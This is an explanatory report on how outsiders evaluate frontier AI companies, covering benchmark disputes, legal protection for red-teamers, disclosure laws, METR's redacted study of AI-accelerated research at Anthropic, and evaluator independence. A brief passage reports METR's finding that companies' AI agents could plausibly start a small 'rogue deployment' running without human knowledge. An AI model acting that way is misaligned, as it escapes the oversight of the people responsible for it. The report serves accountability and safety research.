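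Many of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had noticed that its model appeared less often than others. They wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once. LMArena instead planned to state clearly that all providers may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

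### Who has the answers to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was about who had seen the test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from about 2% for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them.

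Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see them and most of their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch's reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* said the two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model itself on problems it had held back.

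Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access from then on, and it prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not get. Comparing scores on the two groups of problems provides a simple check, since a model that had learned the answers should do worse on the held-out problems. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the held-out ones. On the harder Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The check is fairly weak, however, because only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 were held out. The ten-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is consistent with a sizeable advantage or none.

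In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Keeping a test private protects it from leaking into training data, but also means few people can spot errors in the answer key. On the corrected Tier 4, Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. A model that missed only one problem must have solved nearly all of the held-out ones too, so OpenAI's access can hardly explain the result. But a test on which the best model gets almost everything right is no longer much use for comparing the best models. OpenAI also still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

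### What a paying customer can find out

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. OpenAI included both scores in its own table. Astra led on many other tests, and any index depends on the benchmarks it includes, so these scores do not refute OpenAI's claim. But it is useful for buyers to know that the ranking changes with the choice of tests. Once a model is on sale, a firm like Artificial Analysis can run such comparisons through the same interface as any customer.

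Safeguards still limit what such a firm can measure. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without its production safeguards, but the version it sold at launch refuses to write working attacks.

Customers can learn even less about models that a company has not released. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of a range of new mathematical results from an internal model, along with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can confirm that such a proof is correct, so nobody has to take the company's word that the model found one. But a proof does not show how many attempts failed or what else the model can do. Outsiders need information from inside the company to learn those things, and to check claims about how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

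### Bans and lawsuits

Independent researchers also take a legal risk when they test a model in ways its developer has not approved. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research such as jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent). Researchers who do it anyway may face legal action or lose the account they need to continue their work.

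US law only partly protects outside testers. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reported. Companies can still sue, and someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice may not count as a security researcher. Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office refused, partly because it thought the section did not apply to some common techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that other techniques may still be illegal.

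In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue good-faith researchers working in the public interest (a legal safe harbor) or close their accounts (a technical one). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protections. AI companies had already pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the Federation of American Scientists judged almost a year later that few had kept the pledge.

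In January 2026, the security firm HackerOne launched a standard text that companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It is the closest thing to the proposal since then. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and to waive any terms of service that would interfere with their research. The promise covers only the company's own systems, and only research that people report to it while the program is active. The new frontier AI measures in states such as New York put duties on large developers but contain no safe harbor for researchers.

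One objection is that attackers could use the same protection. Someone seeking instructions for a weapon types much the same prompts as someone testing whether the model will give them, and could claim to be a researcher when caught. The objection is strongest against the promise not to close accounts, because a company that hesitates leaves a real attacker with access to the model. It is weaker against the promise not to sue, since the terms of service deter few serious attackers but may well deter a university researcher who is identifiable and has an employer.

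Longpre and colleagues would protect only research that follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. HackerOne's text similarly requires researchers to report to the company, which an attacker would rather avoid. The hardest question is who decides whether someone acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved this decision to their "sole discretion", and Longpre and colleagues considered giving up that discretion the most important condition for companies to meet. Otherwise a company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. An outside body could decide instead, but it would have to act within hours to help stop an attack in progress. The company could suspend the account in the meantime and restore it if the researcher turned out to be genuine.

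## What is published and what is withheld

An evaluator with good access can learn things that no customer could, but the public learns only what the evaluator is allowed to publish. The law now requires large developers to disclose some information about their models. For any other information, outsiders depend on what a company agrees to release.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares smaller entrants much of the cost. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much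 outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company must describe the kind of material it redacted and justify the redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, but the law doesn't assign anyone to do so routinely. A company that defined "trade secrets" too broadly would probably get away with it unless the attorney general had some other reason to investigate. The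 law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on disclosure to officials than California's rules do. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, so an official reads nearly everything. The public may read very little, because signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, the public reads a redacted document, and usually no official reads the redacted parts.

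The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed many of the criteria for that edition, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score well with claims that nobody has checked.

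### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though no law required this. The two organisations agreed that METR would control the methods and conclusions and that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed METR data on the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build its successors). Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

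Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

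The published benchmark evidence is compatible with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold one. METR's judgement that the acceleration is around twofold rests partly on evidence it could not show. Bot Mutiny lists the main kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, which bear on the most important questions.

| Question | What METR published | What METR could not describe |
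|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with ranges | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | A guess of perhaps 80% | The reasons for the guess, according to Cotra |
| Can it continue? | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" in more autonomous work by AI | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

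Because of the gap in the evidence about AI's share of the speed-up, outsiders cannot rule out a rival explanation. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained at scale to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain a year later.

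METR's findings are partly consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But it believes that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026. If so, nostalgebraist's explanation might cover how the acceleration began but not why it has lasted. An outsider would need METR's reasons to decide between the two accounts, and Anthropic redacted them.

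The interviews METR could describe don't settle what caused the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

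Outsiders can still draw on the headline figure, as Cotra did to estimate how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, then algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

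She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. In the simple economic model she uses, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to three-fold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to ten times as much. This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the polls. The match is weaker support than it looks, because staff may misjudge their own speed and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the part of METR's argument that outsiders cannot check.

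### Withholding without redacting

A company can also keep evidence from the public by dropping a check before the evaluator reaches a conclusion. Midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

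According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. The report still relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers can follow how METR's own opinion changed because METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, written in expectation of changes to Anthropic's report, and explained the differences in an appendix. METR advised people to read the original review.

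The wording of a conclusion can also hide doubts, as "not yet by a factor of 2" did in the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the public version on 14 August. Readers learned of the doubts in the private version only when METR published its findings twelve weeks later, on 5 November.

The public sentence may still have been accurate, though it left out the company's own doubt. Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares progress with the past. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and both statements would be true.

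That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. At the start of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

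### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. He gave the company until 4 December to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic did neither. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline. White called METR's conclusions serious and said the company broadly agreed with them, but gave the same commercial and competitive explanation for all the redactions and for refusing to give the committee the missing material.

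Byrne wrote back that day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee carrying out essential scrutiny. As of 5 December, no public reply had appeared.

White's letter explains why Anthropic doesn't want competitors to read the report, but not why it should be withheld from MPs, who don't train AI models. The company might reasonably worry about leaks, since a Commons committee can publish evidence it receives and parliamentary privilege would prevent a company from suing over the publication. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting a few members and advisers read the report on its premises, without giving them a copy. White's letter does not mention leaks or offer such an arrangement.

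### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding evidence, some better than others. In its October post on independent evaluators, Anthropic argued that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. White's letter cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up rivals.

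Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold information that would directly help someone do harm, such as a working cyberattack or the steps for making a pathogen. Security researchers have long announced that a flaw exists but kept the method of exploiting it private until the flaw is fixed. This warns the public and lets other experts confirm the finding in confidence. But preventing misuse justifies withholding methods much more often than results. Anthropic did not give that reason for its redactions of METR's report, and it would have been hard to defend, because a growth rate or a forecast of benchmark scores would be of little help to someone planning an attack.

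Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold results. It spends heavily to learn how to train better models, and it would lose some of the benefit if competitors could read what it learned for free. Companies in every industry protect such information, and governments usually respect this. But publishing it would mainly hurt the company, whereas everyone has an interest in knowing whether AI is starting to improve itself. Commercial advantage is therefore a reason to limit who reads the evidence, but a weak reason to withhold it from people who don't compete with Anthropic.

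The risk of speeding up rivals is different because the harm could fall on everyone. If AI is advancing too fast for developers to keep it safe, helping slower companies catch up makes the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

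The strength of this argument depends on which details are withheld. METR has already told every developer that AI probably accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's progress, which gives them a strong incentive to copy the company. Estimates of algorithmic progress might show a rival how much it could gain from better algorithms, and an analysis of bottlenecks might show it where to put its researchers. METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI might reveal much less, though it is hard to be sure without seeing them.

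The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost anything the leading company knows could help other companies. As a company gets further ahead, its knowledge could help them more, and it also becomes more important for outsiders to see what the company is doing.

Readers cannot tell from the redactions alone whether a company wants to prevent a race or to win it, but they may be able to tell from its other behaviour. A company mainly worried about a race has little reason to withhold the evidence from a legislature that can keep it confidential. It should also be willing to publish once its rivals have caught up, and to share techniques that make models safer without making them much more capable. Anthropic's answer to Byrne will be some evidence of its motives, though the company could also refuse because it fears leaks.

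### Publishing the evidence or trusting an evaluator

Anthropic addresses the conflict between secrecy and accountability through intermediaries. It gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It wants the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

The case for allowing redactions is fairly strong. Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less without the right to redact, and the public still learned something from the redacted report. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. METR was able to publish scores for unreleased models, which made that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report at all.

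In her September essay calling for more published evidence, Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than having to trust an evaluator's judgement as well.

An intermediary works well when the question has a plain answer, such as whether a company ran a test it promised to run. In its report on Anthropic, however, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The evaluators did not all agree. Another competent team might have reached a different view from the same material, and readers cannot judge how likely that is.

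Cotra expects that publishing evidence would let outside scientists take part in setting safety standards. They would probably weigh safety against speed differently from the companies' employees, because they would also suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less from faster progress. Publication would also help people judge the evaluators, because a company could less easily choose a friendly one if everybody could see that the evaluator's evidence was thin. Evaluators' independence is a concern even with METR, which takes no payment from the companies it studies but accepts access and free tokens from them.

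Companies would also learn from each other. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies already read their competitors' papers and risk reports for practical help with problems such as alignment training and monitoring, but rarely find enough detail to copy what works. She thinks public reports are the main way to share this knowledge, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult.

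Anthropic withholds evidence because competitors might learn from it, while Cotra wants evidence published partly so that they can. Both may be right, but about different information. Publishing how a company catches misbehaving models can help competitors make their own models safer, while publishing how it improved its algorithms can help them make their models more capable. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful as well. An evaluator or regulator would have to decide such cases one at a time, and it seems reasonable to presume at first that evidence about safeguards should be public.

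Cotra does not expect complete openness. METR withheld its prompts and code when it published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but she thinks anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Careful readers can't interpret the Anthropic study as well as the people who worked on it, and that includes Cotra, who was not on the project and did not see the unredacted report. When she wrote about the study in November, she had to take her METR colleagues' view of AI's role on trust.

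### Ways to make redactions more accountable

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to say when a redaction matters. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. For METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. Without such statements, readers could not tell that the GPT-5 report was far easier to rely on than the Anthropic one.

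Every evaluator should have this right, but using it only lets readers know how much they have to take on trust. METR also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. News coverage can easily leave out the warning, too. The summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentioned the doubling but not the redactions or the range of uncertainty.

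An independent arbiter could go further and decide whether each redaction was justified. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so comparing the two versions is practical. But an evaluator is badly placed to judge redactions. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising them could affect its future access to companies. An arbiter with a legal right to see the documents would not risk losing access.

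A body that reviews redactions would need a standard to apply, and the grounds for redaction in California's law could be a starting point. The company would have to show that a passage fell under one of them, and that a summary or a rounded number would not protect the information just as well. For example, Anthropic might have to explain why METR could not publish even a rough range for algorithmic progress. The main difficulty is finding suitable reviewers. They have to understand AI research well enough to know whether an estimate would help a rival, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies or used to.

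Legislatures could read the material in confidence, as Byrne has proposed. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike Byrne's Commons committee, Congress can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which would give it more leverage.

Lawmakers given access to the redacted evidence would need technical advisers, ideally with no stake in any developer, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers found it hard to interpret. They also could not explain to voters exactly what had persuaded them. But they could find out whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion, question the company about it and write laws accordingly. The public would then no longer depend only on an evaluator whose access the company controls.

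Delayed publication would eventually give everyone the evidence. It addresses the commercial and racing arguments for withholding well, because a company's technical secrets lose value as its rivals catch up. It addresses the misuse argument less well, because a dangerous method may stay dangerous until somebody has built a defence. Companies and evaluators could agree on a publication date before the work starts, so that the company cannot keep postponing it if the results are embarrassing.

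Choosing the length of the delay is difficult. At the pace METR estimated, a six-month delay would cover as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year. Brinsa similarly argues that any oversight has to happen between an advance inside a company and its disclosure. Delayed evidence would often arrive too late to influence a decision about the model it describes, so evaluators would still have to publish their conclusions at once.

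The evidence would still be useful later for judging the evaluators. If METR could publish its reasons for the 80% estimate in a year, other researchers could check whether those reasons also ruled out nostalgebraist's explanation, and decide how far to trust METR's next report.

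## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

When a company redacts the evidence, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters what the evaluator could lose by displeasing the company. The obvious loss is a fee. METR doesn't take one, but companies control several other things that evaluators need.

### What an evaluator can lose

Future access matters most. If Anthropic shut METR out, no other company could supply Anthropic's training records or unreleased models. An evaluator that loses access to a frontier developer loses a large part of what it studies, and can't replace it the way an accountant can replace a lost client.

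METR acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Without these computing credits, it would have to raise the money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

Some companies have also held a veto over publication. Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review of its misalignment claim. It didn't, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to minor edits and did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto gives an evaluator who knows about it a reason to drop the sentence most likely to provoke it. Outsiders never see the reports that a company blocks, so they cannot tell how often this happens.

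Friendships and career hopes can also influence evaluators. AI companies and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists, many of whom know each other. Someone checking a company this year may hope to work there next year, and that hope can affect their judgment even if the company hasn't offered them a job.

### How honest evaluators become biased

Evaluators don't have to lie to favor the developers that pay them. Psychologists led by Max Bazerman have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try, and give the client the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Evaluators of frontier AI have many chances to do the same, because much of the evidence has more than one plausible reading.

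A company's choice of evaluator can also introduce bias, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten honest evaluators are consistently strict or lenient to different degrees, and their risk estimates vary around the right answer with standard deviation σ. A company that knows these leanings and hires the most lenient evaluator will get a risk estimate about 1.5σ too low, on average. A company that submits ten variants of a model to a leaderboard benefits for the same statistical reason. A rule against false reports won't help, because the evaluator reports what it believes. Strict evaluators may also get less work and eventually leave the field, which makes the remaining ones more lenient as a group.

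### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year randomized experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

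The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

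Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

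Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants that were under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings.

| Rules | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

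The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors often reported readings just below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Some of this continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings in that range, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

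Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, in addition to any effect it had on which firms took part. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

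Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They expect the changes to depend on each other. For example, re-checks would do little if auditors still won customers by being known as lenient, and a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by bribing the auditor if nobody checked the readings.

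### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Many of Gujarat's auditors were also making up numbers, so the experiment provides less evidence about unconscious bias. There is no evidence that AI evaluators make up numbers, but random assignment should help with honest evaluators too, because it prevents companies from choosing lenient ones.

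The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that hires evaluators for all of them, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. The fund would have to pay evaluators enough to cover the work. In Gujarat, the going rate didn't, so the fixed fee was nearly double that rate.

Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. In October 2026, Anthropic named three outside evaluators it was working with: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Accenture. These three can't easily replace one another, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about misalignment. Rotating evaluators between companies would also give more people access to each company's secrets. But someone other than the company could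 choose the evaluator, even from a list of three, and the company would then lose some of the advantage of picking a friendly one.

Re-checks need something definite to measure. An engineering college could test the same chimney as the auditor, using the same method. As Cotra points out, there is no comparable method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so two careful teams could reach different answers without either making a mistake. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that outside evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes. A second team could at least rerun a benchmark, regrade a sample of transcripts or recalculate a growth rate. But paying evaluators for accuracy on these tasks might be a mistake if it drew them away from important questions that nobody can re-check.

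The biggest difference is that a plant in Gujarat couldn't legally keep auditors out, while an AI company can usually end an evaluator's access whenever it likes. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure, though roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year, some saying the rule didn't apply to them. METR already charges nothing and depends on AI companies mainly for access, so changing who pays would do little to make it more independent.

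### METR's study of four companies

METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. Starting in February 2026, it ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust. It published this unflattering finding even though it needed the companies' cooperation. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, but this time the companies saw a draft a week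 before publication and had no right to approve the public report.

Each company also decided which of its private information METR could disclose. Before approving any disclosure, a company could leave the study without METR telling anyone. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

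METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that they were wrong. Leaving out a weak and unimportant claim is normal editing. But if an evaluator holds unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true. Readers can't check whether METR did this without seeing the claims it left out.

The right to leave silently is more troubling. If a fifth company had joined the study and left when the results looked bad, the public could not tell. The published results would then describe only the companies that stayed. The threat of leaving also gives a company influence over the evaluator, even if it never leaves. METR may have needed to offer this option to get four competitors to take part in something so new. A later study could avoid the problem by announcing the participants at the start.

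Avoiding comparisons has a cost as well, because customers need them to reward the more careful developers.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

The access that Anthropic announced in October came with better terms. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes them. METR's six staff members have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up its right to veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic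 removed.

These terms fix several weaknesses of the earlier arrangements. For METR's November report, for example, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. How much the new terms help will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. The terms also don't stop the company from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison angered the blogger SE Gyges, who had already attacked it in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first proposed embedding evaluators. Gyges (2026) says flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check.

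Gyges mainly objects that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can remove METR at any time, while a bank has no such power over its inspectors.

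Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, and traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to nonprofit work on AI, are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

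According to its published policies, METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it can't remove.

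The ban on employees' donations doesn't cover a foundation whose donors own shares in an AI company, so it doesn't fully answer Gyges. But having many funders makes it less likely that any one can influence METR's findings. The social ties seem a more serious problem than the funding, because they are direct and METR confirms them. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less biased.

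METR's record is some evidence on the other side. An evaluator that was afraid to offend Anthropic would probably not have criticised its risk report as strongly as METR did in October. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in that review, as it had in May, so its record can't show what it would do if it thought a rating was badly wrong.

Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, and METR used to say much the same. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR did not claim to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR is better understood as a well-informed investigator that works by permission. It can find out a great deal, but it is not a substitute for an inspector with legal powers.

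### When a company says no

Public funding doesn't guarantee evaluators access to models either. The UK's AI Security Institute needs no money from AI companies, but it couldn't test Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic declined to submit the model in September. Semafor reported that the decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

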